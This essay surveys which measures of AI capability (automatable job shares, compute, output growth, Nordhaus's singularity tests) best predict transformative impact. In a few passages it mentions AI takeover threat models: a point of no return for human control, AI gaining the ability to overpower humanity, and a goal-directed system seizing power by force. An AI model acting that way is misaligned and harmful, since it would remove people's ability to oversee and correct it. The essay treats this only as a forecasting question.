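# Which measures of AI capability are good proxies for transformative impact

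## What a measure of AI capability is meant to predict

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters have argued about its arrival for at least a decade, but nobody can observe a transformation of that size until it has happened. They therefore use proxies, which are quantities people can observe now that stand in for one they cannot observe yet. Some forecasters count the jobs that AI could do or measure the share of AI research it carries out. Others track the length of task it can finish or its effect on economic output.

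Waiting to observe transformative impact directly would be a poor plan, because it can take decades to show up in economic output. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo points out in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, but growth in gross world product (the world's total economic output in a year) really picked up only around 1850. An observer who relied on output alone would have noticed the revolution about ninety years late.

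People also have to make decisions early. Ajeya Cotra wrote a draft forecast of transformative AI in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she said that a real chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years justified spending aimed at particular institutions and at the machine learning researchers working at the time. She said that if the plausible range had been 40 to 80 years, slow investments such as work with high school students would have looked better, and Open Philanthropy would probably have talked much less about AI.

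### Definitions of transformative AI

The comparison with the two revolutions comes from Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted a term for impact that left aside whether a machine has feelings, or whether it can do everything a person can. Since the comparison leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed definition with three routes, any one of which is enough:

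- AI could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of total world wages.
- A technology that is itself built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of the transition.

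Karnofsky notes that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference matters for measurement because his rough definition describes what happens to the world, while the first two routes of the detailed one describe what AI can do. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a later post on his blog Cold Takes, focuses on the scientific route, meaning AI that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

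In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complains that most people underestimate the scale of change the term implies and hear something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the change from the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world war. The comparison between AI and the industrial revolution is still loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to bring about change on that scale.

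Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, assuming that people use it everywhere it would be profitable. She chose this definition by analogy with an earlier tenfold acceleration, when growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. From today's rate, a tenfold increase means growth of roughly 20–30% a year, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives the same figure for her definition. The economy would then double in two and a half to four years, compared with about 25 years now.

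The clause about profitable use defines transformative AI by what the software could do to growth, so growth statistics cannot establish whether the software exists. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Cotra says developers could decide to turn their systems to military advantage, in which case the full growth might never appear. A test of tenfold acceleration could also miss a large transformation that happened slowly. Growth of 1% a year for 150 years multiplies output by more than four, and if AI contributed to that growth, it could help make the world unrecognisable without ever meeting the test.

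### Three outcomes under one name

People who use these definitions are trying to predict different events. Some want to predict economic transformation, with output growing many times faster than it does now. Others want to predict self-accelerating AI progress, in which AI takes over AI R&D (the research and engineering that produce better AI systems) and the better systems then do that work even faster. A third group worries about the loss of human control. Kokotajlo, who belongs to this group, wants to forecast the date of the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.

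These outcomes could arrive together, but they might not. The working paper *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* reviews economists' models of a world in which machines can do essentially all work. In those models, fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change, but might not produce it alone.

Kokotajlo similarly separates growth from control, arguing that both are effects of advances in AI capability. One set of abilities accelerates the economy and another brings the point of no return, each after its own delay. Anyone who uses growth to predict when control will be lost therefore has to show that the two sets of abilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. This argument puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it doesn't establish how far apart the two events will be or which will come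 first. Kokotajlo allows that growth could speed up years before the point of no return.

Whether a proxy is good therefore depends on which impact it is meant to predict. The number of accountants whose work AI could do is directly relevant to the economy, but has little to do with whether people could still switch off a system they had come to distrust.

### From a passed test to a change in output

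Even someone who cares only about the economy has to distinguish four stages: AI passes a test, work becomes automatable, work is actually automated, and economic output changes.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could pass the bar exam but could not practise law. The Second Thoughts blog post *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023) said it lacked memory, reliable extended reasoning, and a firm grasp of known facts. Those gaps describe an old model, but the distinction between passing a professional exam and doing the job still applies.

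Work is automatable when existing AI could do it at acceptable quality and cost, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how fast AI might go from significant to transformative, defines this more precisely. AI can "readily perform" a task if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations that prioritised them could finish within a year. A task would not qualify if a law firm needed five years to reorganise its files before AI could do it. For AI to "fully automate" a task, the report also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion comparable ones a day. By this standard, an AI that did excellent legal work but was too expensive to run in more than one copy would leave nearly all legal work unautomated.

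Automated work is work that AI does in practice. Licensing rules, liability and habit can keep a profession at the previous stage for years. Firms also sometimes deploy AI before it is ready, as Second Thoughts warns, and a count of automated jobs would then overstate what the technology can do.

Output comes last, and it can rise surprisingly little, because building a house, for example, requires materials and machines that thinking can't replace. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, unlimited cognitive labour raises economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Going from 100 billion human-level AI systems to a trillion might then raise output by much less than a factor of two. The report therefore treats the speed of capability progress and the speed of impact as separate quantities, either of which can be faster than the other.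 Regulation might spread the economic effects of very capable AI over decades. In an extreme case, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy until a system with its own goals takes power by force, and the impact comes all at once.

Most measures of AI apply to the first two stages, while most of the economic change that forecasters care about happens in the fourth. Forecasters who use these measures to predict that change are therefore making an assumption about delays, even if they don't state it.

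### What makes a proxy good

A proxy should change before the impact it is meant to predict. The displacement of workers from a job is solid evidence about the real world, but Second Thoughts calls it a lagging indicator for many jobs, because regulation and general friction slow deployment even where AI can do the work. A measure that only registers displacement afterwards is little help to someone who wants time to prepare for it.

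A measure of AI capability should also cover the abilities that cause the outcome it is meant to predict. Chess is the classic example of a measure that failed to do this. People took it as a test of whether a computer could reason like a human, because playing well seemed to require reasoning and skill at chess is simple to score. But computers turned out to need only a mechanical search through possible moves and some rules of thumb for judging positions. Skill at chess was therefore not a sign of general reasoning in machines, even though the two are correlated in humans. The bar exam misled people in much the same way.

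A proxy should also be measurable, so that two people who disagree beforehand can agree afterwards on what it shows. "AI writes a good novel" fails this test because critics would dispute whether the novel was good. Even a measure that looks objective can fail to reflect progress. Suppose the proxy is the percentage of open requests on public software projects that AI can resolve. As AI improves, it clears the requests it can handle, leaving open the ones it cannot, so the score stays near zero however good the systems become. One remedy is to fix the set of tasks at a particular date. Karnofsky did so with the jobs of 2016, and the *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

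Finally, a proxy should be hard to game. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book by a simple program called Racter. It met the milestone of a first book written by a computer, although the prose was close to nonsense and any sales came from the novelty of its author. Published test sets can be gamed less visibly, because solutions can leak into the data on which developers train later models.

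The criteria conflict. Closed tests are easy to score but tend to miss what matters. Real work is more relevant, but it changes as AI changes it. Cotra's choice of proxy shows the trade-off. She forecast the year in which a developer could afford the computing power to train a "transformative model", a single system that would have the required impact if many copies ran everywhere. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of her report, part of the appeal was that computing power has a standard unit, while "data" and "algorithms" do not.

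Computing power was easy to measure, but its link to transformative impact was hard to establish. She told Filan that her estimates of how much computation such a model would need spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The proxy could also predict the transformation too late or too early. Several specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could, or a shortage of training data might cause delays even after the computing power had become affordable.

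### The bottleneck formula

How much of the work a proxy has to cover is partly a matter of arithmetic. Take a process that lasts one unit of time, and let AI make a share *s* of it *k* times faster. That share used to take *s* and now takes *s/k*. The rest still takes 1 − *s*. The new total is 1 − *s* + *s/k*, so the whole process runs faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s/k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When *k* is very large, *s/k* is close to zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − *s*), so the overall speedup depends almost entirely on the bottleneck, the part that has not sped up.

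| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Almost instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 90% | 5.3x | 9.2x | 10x |
| 99% | 9.2x | 50x | 100x |

When 50% of the work is automated, a perfect machine does barely better than a fairly good one, because the other half takes as long as before. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% increases the maximum speedup tenfold. This is why forecasters choose thresholds close to 100%. In *AI Timelines*, for example, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated when 99% of currently fully remote jobs will be automatable. A threshold of 100% would be less practical, since a single unusual occupation could prevent it from ever being met.

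Karnofsky's threshold of half of world wages looks low beside these figures, since the formula alone gives only a doubling at that level. But he chose it partly because he expected that an AI with such broad abilities would far surpass people in some fields, and would probably meet one of his other conditions as a result.

The effect of a speedup depends on the process being sped up. If a factory makes everything ten times faster, its output rises tenfold once but may then grow no faster than before. Speeding up a research field tenfold raises the rate of discovery for as long as there are discoveries to make at that pace, and only this case resembles the lasting acceleration in Cotra's definition.

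The formula also assumes that nobody can skip the remaining work, replace it with something else or put more people on it. If a project consists of 90 days of desk work and a 10-day laboratory trial, and AI reduces the desk work to nothing, the project takes 10 days and the gain is tenfold. But if the people AI has freed can help to run the trial in 5 days, the gain is twentyfold, and if a simulation can replace the trial, the gain is larger still. Such shifts of labor are normal in an economy, and the *Takeoff speeds report* models them by moving people whose tasks AI takes over to tasks it has not yet automated. The formula can also overstate the gain. If someone has to spend 5 extra days checking the AI's output, the project takes 15 days and the gain falls below sevenfold.

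## The view that the share of jobs AI could do is the best measure

Forecasters who expect AI to transform the economy by doing people's work often track the share of that work it could do. Tom Davidson chose such a measure for his *Takeoff speeds report* because tests of AI usually score one system on one narrow kind of problem, and he wanted a quantity that would describe what all AI systems together can do across all cognitive work. The scale is also easy to interpret, since 0% means every task still needs a person and 100% means none does.

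The share of jobs AI could do does not depend on how the AI works. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra said that the first AI to replace OpenAI's engineers would write code by instinct, as a grizzly bear catches salmon. Its instinct would come from training, but it would learn unfamiliar skills less readily than a person. Partly for that reason, she disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which suggests a machine with human flexibility. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected AI to pass some of the usual tests for AGI while failing others, so that it might pass for human in casual conversation and still be unable to hold an ordinary job. People can estimate the share of jobs without settling this dispute, whether they expect thousands of specialised programs or a single program that learns as people do.

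Delays in adoption also don't affect this measure, because it counts the work AI could do rather than the work it does. It should therefore change before the economy does.

There is some evidence that people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about this share. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, an AI developer. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least 80% of the work they do now, compared with 5% of US workers. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar. The staff and the public therefore seem to agree roughly on how employment would change if AI could do a given share of their work. However, the two groups have different jobs, and both could be wrong about unemployment.

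### Definitions of the share

The main versions differ in which work they cover and in how well AI has to do it:

- OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- The participants in *AI Timelines* estimated when AI would "be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs".
- Davidson estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to fully automate 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.
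- AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about both tasks and occupations. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the wording. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" exists when "all occupations are fully automatable", by the same standard of quality and cost.
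- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a stricter standard of quality. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

OpenAI's phrase is the least precise, since "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. The remote-jobs question leaves out any job that must be done in person, so robotics barely affects the answer. Davidson's cognitive tasks cover much more, because they include the thinking in physical jobs. Plumbers can't work remotely, for example, but Davidson counts the thinking they do to interpret what they see and hear, choose a plan and decide what to do from second to second.

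Davidson weights tasks by earnings, so a task that took up 2% of the world's paid hours at twice the average wage would count for 4% of his total. His measure leaves out the price of the AI. When he wrote, a chip that rented for about $1 an hour did roughly a tenth of the computation he attributed to a human brain, so renting enough chips to match a brain cost around $10 an hour, and he expected that price to fall. He allows that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case he says the date at which automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful.

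Jobs change as AI takes over parts of them. Suppose an accountant spent 80% of her time on bookkeeping in 2023 and 20% advising clients, and AI then takes over the bookkeeping. If she moves to advising full time, AI can do 80% of her 2023 job and none of her present one. The word "current" in the remote-jobs question and Davidson's 2020 weights both make the old job the standard, so the answer gradually stops reflecting the work people do. Epoch AI, in a review of research on predicting automation, notes that technology has dramatically changed the work of secretaries and software engineers without fully automating either occupation. When AI makes one task more productive, the tasks that complement it become more important.

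### How much the wording changes the forecast

AI researchers expect machines to be able to do every occupation decades after they can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A consistent forecaster would not give a later date for occupations, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first AI Impacts survey, which already showed this gap. The latest figures are from the fourth survey, as reported by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Each date in the table is the year by which the researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of machines reaching that point.

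| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Or they may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines,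 although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Even the form in which researchers give their forecasts affects the results. In the 2023 survey, half of the respondents gave the probability that machines would reach a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. For the all-tasks question, the first method put the 50% date 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also warns that wording strongly affects expert surveys.

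The answers in the latest survey also predate much recent progress, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu, only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the 1,580 in the analysis probably include too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal AI Impacts sampled. The change between surveys is probably more informative than any of the forecast dates, because both forecasts moved earlier while the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same.

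The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026. The median expert expected AI to meet its professional-level standard, which covers every non-physical profession, in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) said 2047. Both forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. For software, the experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, and superforecasters gave the same chance by 2028. The experts therefore expected AI to reach the software milestone about twenty years before the professional-level standard.

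The last few percent of work may take up much of that time. For *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and gave it a 50% chance of being able to do 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. By that forecast, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as going from 21.5% to 90%. This stretch matters because the bottleneck formula allows a far larger speedup at 99% than at 90%. Someone who waits for 99% could therefore wait through decades of large economic change.

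However, researchers have a poor idea of which work will come last. When AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, their own field. Looking back on the dialogue in early 2025, Cotra observed that AI agents were far more useful to programmers than to almost anyone else. The slow final stretch may also be shorter than people expect if AI that can do 90% of the work speeds up research on automating the rest, as it does in Davidson's model.

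### The 2023 dialogue

Forecasters can disagree widely even when they answer the same question. Oliver Habryka, who moderated *AI Timelines*, took the question about 99% of fully remote jobs from a slide deck of Cotra's. Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Cotra gave 13, and Erdil gave 40. Habryka called the question very far from a perfect way to define AI risk, and he thought most people would expect whatever they meant by "timelines" to arrive sooner. He used it because he guessed it would still reveal most of the three forecasters' differences.

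Kokotajlo thought that larger versions of existing language models would be enough, with a few years of tinkering. Cotra found his scenario plausible but gave it about half the probability he did. She had expected the AI products of 2023 to arrive in 2021, and she thought that making an impressive system reliable enough to use would keep taking longer than it seemed. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a model like Davidson's, which forecasts AI mainly from computing power, would turn out to have captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI, which greatly lengthened his forecast. He put the chance that AGI would take more than 75 years at one in three.

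The participants returned to these forecasts in early 2025, after Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had reviewed them. Greenblatt judged that the main disagreements were still live. Kokotajlo's picture of 2024 had been somewhat too aggressive, he thought, but progress was substantially faster than in the future Erdil had described. Erdil had imagined AI companies with revenue of around $30 billion a year after ten years, and Greenblatt's extrapolation reached that figure in three. (Kokotajlo replied that the scenario Greenblatt was judging had been a thought experiment, one year faster than his median.)

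Cotra had made her forecast much shorter because AI agents were improving on tests of programming and similar work almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had again overestimated how much people other than programmers would use them. She had expected an assistant to book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it before AI could do hour-long coding tasks. Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027 for AGI. Erdil said he would now put complete automation of remote jobs 30 years away instead of 40.

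None of them revised a forecast because the share of automatable remote jobs had changed. They pointed to test scores, revenue and everyday use, because nobody had measured the share itself. Davidson admits that most of his quantities are not straightforward to measure, at least not yet. A threshold of 99% is especially hard to check. A tester who picked remote jobs at random would need AI to succeed at about 300 in a row before being 95% confident that it could do 99% of them, and a fair trial of a single job might last months. According to Epoch AI's review, the strongest sign that a task can be automated is that someone has automated it. But a forecaster who waits for that sign also has to wait for adoption, and much of the measure's appeal was that it avoided this wait.

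The share is therefore more useful as a common target for forecasts than as a reading of present progress. Even as a target, it may come at the wrong time for people who worry about losing control of AI. Kokotajlo expects four thresholds in this order:

1. AI can do 99% of the remote tasks of 2023.
2. AI has the ability to overpower humanity.
3. AI can do 99% of all the tasks of 2023, including physical ones.
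4. AI actually does 99% of those tasks.

He reasons that overpowering humanity would take a general-purpose agent capable of difficult, original research, and that such an agent could also do nearly all remote work. The agent would not need the sophisticated robots that physical jobs require. He therefore puts the ability to do all tasks third, although he expects it in the same year as the two thresholds before it, possibly the same month. Actual automation would take longer, since companies would have to build the robots, find enough computing power and replace workers who were slow to leave.

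If Kokotajlo is right, a count that includes physical work would reach 99% only after AI could take control, and a count of remote work would reach it a few months before then at best. A lower threshold would give more warning. Job counts would also hardly change if AI automated all the work of AI researchers, because there are so few of them.

### How researchers estimate the share

Most estimates start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities each occupation involves. Researchers then judge how well AI could do the work. In 2013 Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated in the near future. Frey and Osborne then extended the answers to other occupations with a statistical model that used nine O*NET skill variables, covering areas such as manual dexterity, creativity and social intelligence.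 They estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues looked at the tasks within jobs and found only 9% of jobs at high risk across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. As in the AI Impacts surveys, the results depended heavily on whether the researchers asked about tasks or whole occupations.

Exposure scores estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, based on descriptions of its tasks, so they count partial help as well. According to Epoch AI's review, Eloundou and colleagues rated O*NET tasks in 2023 by whether ChatGPT or a similar system could make them more than twice as fast. People with experience of these systems and GPT-4 both gave ratings, and the two sets agreed closely. This standard is clearer than most, but it measures whether AI can speed up work. If AI more than halves the time each task in a job takes,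 the whole job counts as exposed, even though AI may be unable to do any of it alone.

Other researchers have tried to rely less on opinion. In 2019 Webb extracted verb-noun pairs from AI patents and matched them with the tasks in O*NET, reasoning that patents show what inventors are trying to automate. Felten and colleagues linked progress on AI tests to the abilities occupations require.

These methods produce very different results. Epoch AI compared several of them across occupations and found that the two most similar AI-focused measures shared only 8% of their variation, while the others were uncorrelated. The measures might capture different aspects of AI, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but a forecaster who wants one number for the share of automatable work cannot simply use a published score.

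Scores also go out of date. The patents in Webb's data predate generative AI, and his method gave sales and office work low ratings. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings describe systems like those of 2023. Researchers can rate the tasks again whenever AI improves, but a higher score may then partly reflect a change in the raters' judgment.

A better approach is to have AI do the tasks and let experienced workers judge the results. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 such judgments on more than 6,000 text-based tasks drawn from O*NET. On tasks that take people around an hour and a half, AI models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. They also found that AI was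 improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas, which makes a broad share more sensible to track.

Their figures are still not a share of jobs. They chose tasks that language models could attempt, and the projection is for work of minimally sufficient quality. Small failure rates also compound over a whole job. If a job has 20 tasks and AI succeeds at each 97% of the time, it has a 54% chance of completing all 20 without a failure, assuming failures are independent. At 88%, the chance is only 8%. People make mistakes too, and both people and AI can correct some of them, so this calculation exaggerates the difference between task and job. But compounding explains why AI can score well on separate tasks and succeed much less often on the complete projects in tests such as the Remote Labor Index.

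### Remote work and the rest of the economy

The best-known estimate of how much work can be done remotely comes from Dingel and Neiman, who studied nearly 1,000 US occupations during the 2020 pandemic. They ruled out jobs whose workers said, for example, that they worked outdoors every day or used email less than once a month. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs accounted for about 46% of wages. Both shares are less than half, so an AI that could do all of these jobs would still fall short of OpenAI's threshold of "most economically valuable work".

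An essay from Epoch AI used GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET and classified 34% as remote. That is a share of tasks, not jobs, so it isn't directly comparable to Dingel and Neiman's similar figure. Remote tasks are scattered across occupations, and only 13% of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labeled remote. The essay suggests that Dingel and Neiman's figure is higher than this because of looser standards during the pandemic, when people accepted remote versions of services they would normally expect in person. The 99% in the dialogue's question therefore applies only to a minority of jobs, and the size of that minority is rather uncertain.

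The other two-thirds of tasks might limit what remote automation could achieve. How much they would limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can use one kind of work in place of another. If remote work becomes 1% cheaper relative to in-person work, firms increase their use of it relative to in-person work by roughly σ%. When σ is below 1, firms cannot make much use of the cheaper work, and its share of the economy shrinks, as happened to farming, which once made up most of the output in many countries and is now 1–2% of it in the United States. When σ is above 1, the share grows, as it did for British textiles after the introduction of powered looms.

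Epoch AI uses a standard formula for total output *Y*:

*Y* = *A* [*αR*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*N*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*).

*R* is the amount of remote work, *N* the amount of in-person work, *α* the weight of remote work and *A* the level of technology. The essay models automation as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in *R*, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. It also assumes that about half the people AI displaces move into in-person work.

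In the pessimistic case, σ is 0.5, a value that economists often use for the trade-off between food and other goods, and output roughly doubles. With σ at 0.5, *ρ* is −1. If *R* and *N* both start at 1, output is 1 / (0.34/*R* + 0.66/*N*), which is the bottleneck formula when *N* stays fixed. As *R* grows very large, the first term approaches zero and output approaches *N*/0.66, or about 1.5 times *N*. The displaced workers raise the in-person workforce from 66% of the total to 83%, so *N* rises to about 1.26 and output is limited to about 1.9, however much remote work is added. There is no such limit when σ is above 1, and in the essay's optimistic case, with σ at 10, output grows more than tenfold.

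The essay favours the optimistic case, mainly because of what happened in the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to remote work, but output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. The essay argues that output would have fallen much further if in-person work were a severe bottleneck. It also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled labour can replace each other. Most were between 1 and 3, but the true value seemed closer to 4 after allowing for selective publication.

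The pandemic is weak evidence for a σ as high as 10. Many people took their existing work home, which suggests that much of it had never needed an office. The essay acknowledges this possibility and replies that AI could then automate more work than the 34% figure implies, so the effect would still be very large. But the pandemic did not make remote work a hundred times more plentiful, and nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff mostly kept working in person. It therefore shows little about whether vast amounts of remote work could make up for a shortage of in-person work. Output statistics may also have missed a fall in quality, for instance when doctors saw patients by video.

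Values of σ between the two cases are easier to defend, and anything above 1 removes the ceiling in the formula, though shortages of materials and machines could still create one. If the changes took a decade, the pessimistic case would mean growth of just over 7% a year, well below the 20–30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. A tenfold increase would mean more than 25% a year, which is within that range. Both cases assume that AI can do all remote work, so even if we measured the share perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the result would be transformative.

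## The view that measured economic effects are what count

Figures for output, productivity, wages and revenue could show whether AI is transforming the economy. They reflect the work that AI does in practice, so a system that passes tests but fails at real jobs hardly changes them. They are also hard to game, since customers stop paying for a useless model. And economists can compare recent US productivity growth with every decade since the 1890s, whereas most tests of AI are only a few years old.

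Economic figures can be hard to interpret, though. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson looked at the same year and concluded that a productivity "liftoff" had begun, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Brynjolfsson thinks productivity follows a J-curve, in which firms first spend effort on reorganising and only see the gains later. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators from the group he directs, showed no break in productivity growth as of July 2026.

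Spending on AI can raise output before anyone uses the technology. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that spending on data centres and related capital produced roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025.

### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 that forecasters use world output to settle whether AI "takeoff" is slow or fast. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Under Christiano's definition, it is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries and fast if it took minutes to days. His definition is much harder to check because, as AI Impacts points out, the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened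 are generally ambiguous.

Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any past growth in the world economy. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought people would build somewhat weaker systems before incredibly powerful ones. If the most powerful AI could make output grow by 100% a year, a weaker predecessor might make it grow by 50%, probably years earlier. He also considered growth a good indicator of other effects, including military advantage, but Kokotajlo argues that people could lose control of AI before growth speeds up.

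The test can give a surprising answer even if the technology advances gradually. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes AI as a small, fast-growing part of the economy that has no major effect on the total until it is close to transformative. A comment on the post shows that whether this happens depends on how fast AI's output grows. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% of human output to 300%, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced only about 1% as much as people did. AI alone therefore roughly doubled the total over those four years, and growth in human output takes it past double, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

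If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. Total output would have grown by about 12% over the previous four years, plus any growth in human output, so the takeoff would count as fast and someone watching world output would have had almost no warning.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

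Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear earlier. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, which is close to Christiano's four-year doubling. His model divides production between labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and the like:

growth of output = *c* × (growth of capital + growth in capital's productivity) + (1 − *c*) × growth of labour

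Here *c* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income. How *c* changes depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labour. If σ is below 1, *c* falls towards zero, and better computers eventually become irrelevant to growth. If σ is above 1, *c* rises towards 1. The economy then consists almost entirely of machines that produce more machines, and growth has no upper limit. In Nordhaus's simulation of an economy with constant labour, a σ of 1.25 and capital that became 10% more productive each year, growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years.

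In this model, a fall in labour's share of income would be better evidence of a singularity than a fall in wages. Capital ends up with nearly all income, but total income grows so fast that by year 80 wages are rising by 200% a year.

Nordhaus derived five tests from the model and added a sixth for errors in the statistics. The Stanford lab keeps three of them in its tracker.

| What should happen before a singularity | Nordhaus, US data to about 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
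|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Ambiguous, σ is near 1 | Dropped, hard to estimate promptly |
| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | Dropped, the ratio might fall instead |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes | Mild to strong evidence |
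| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped, no regular data |

Nordhaus extended the trends for the two tests with positive results. Capital's share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and in his simulation growth passes 20% when that share passes 80%. At that pace, the singularity would come around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital put it more than a century away. *Are we approaching the singularity?* reports that his 2021 published version still says it will not come before 2100.

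These dates assume the trends continue at the same pace. If growth takes off only once machines reach some threshold of ability, past data might contain no sign of it. A negative result is therefore better evidence that the singularity has not begun than that it is a century away.

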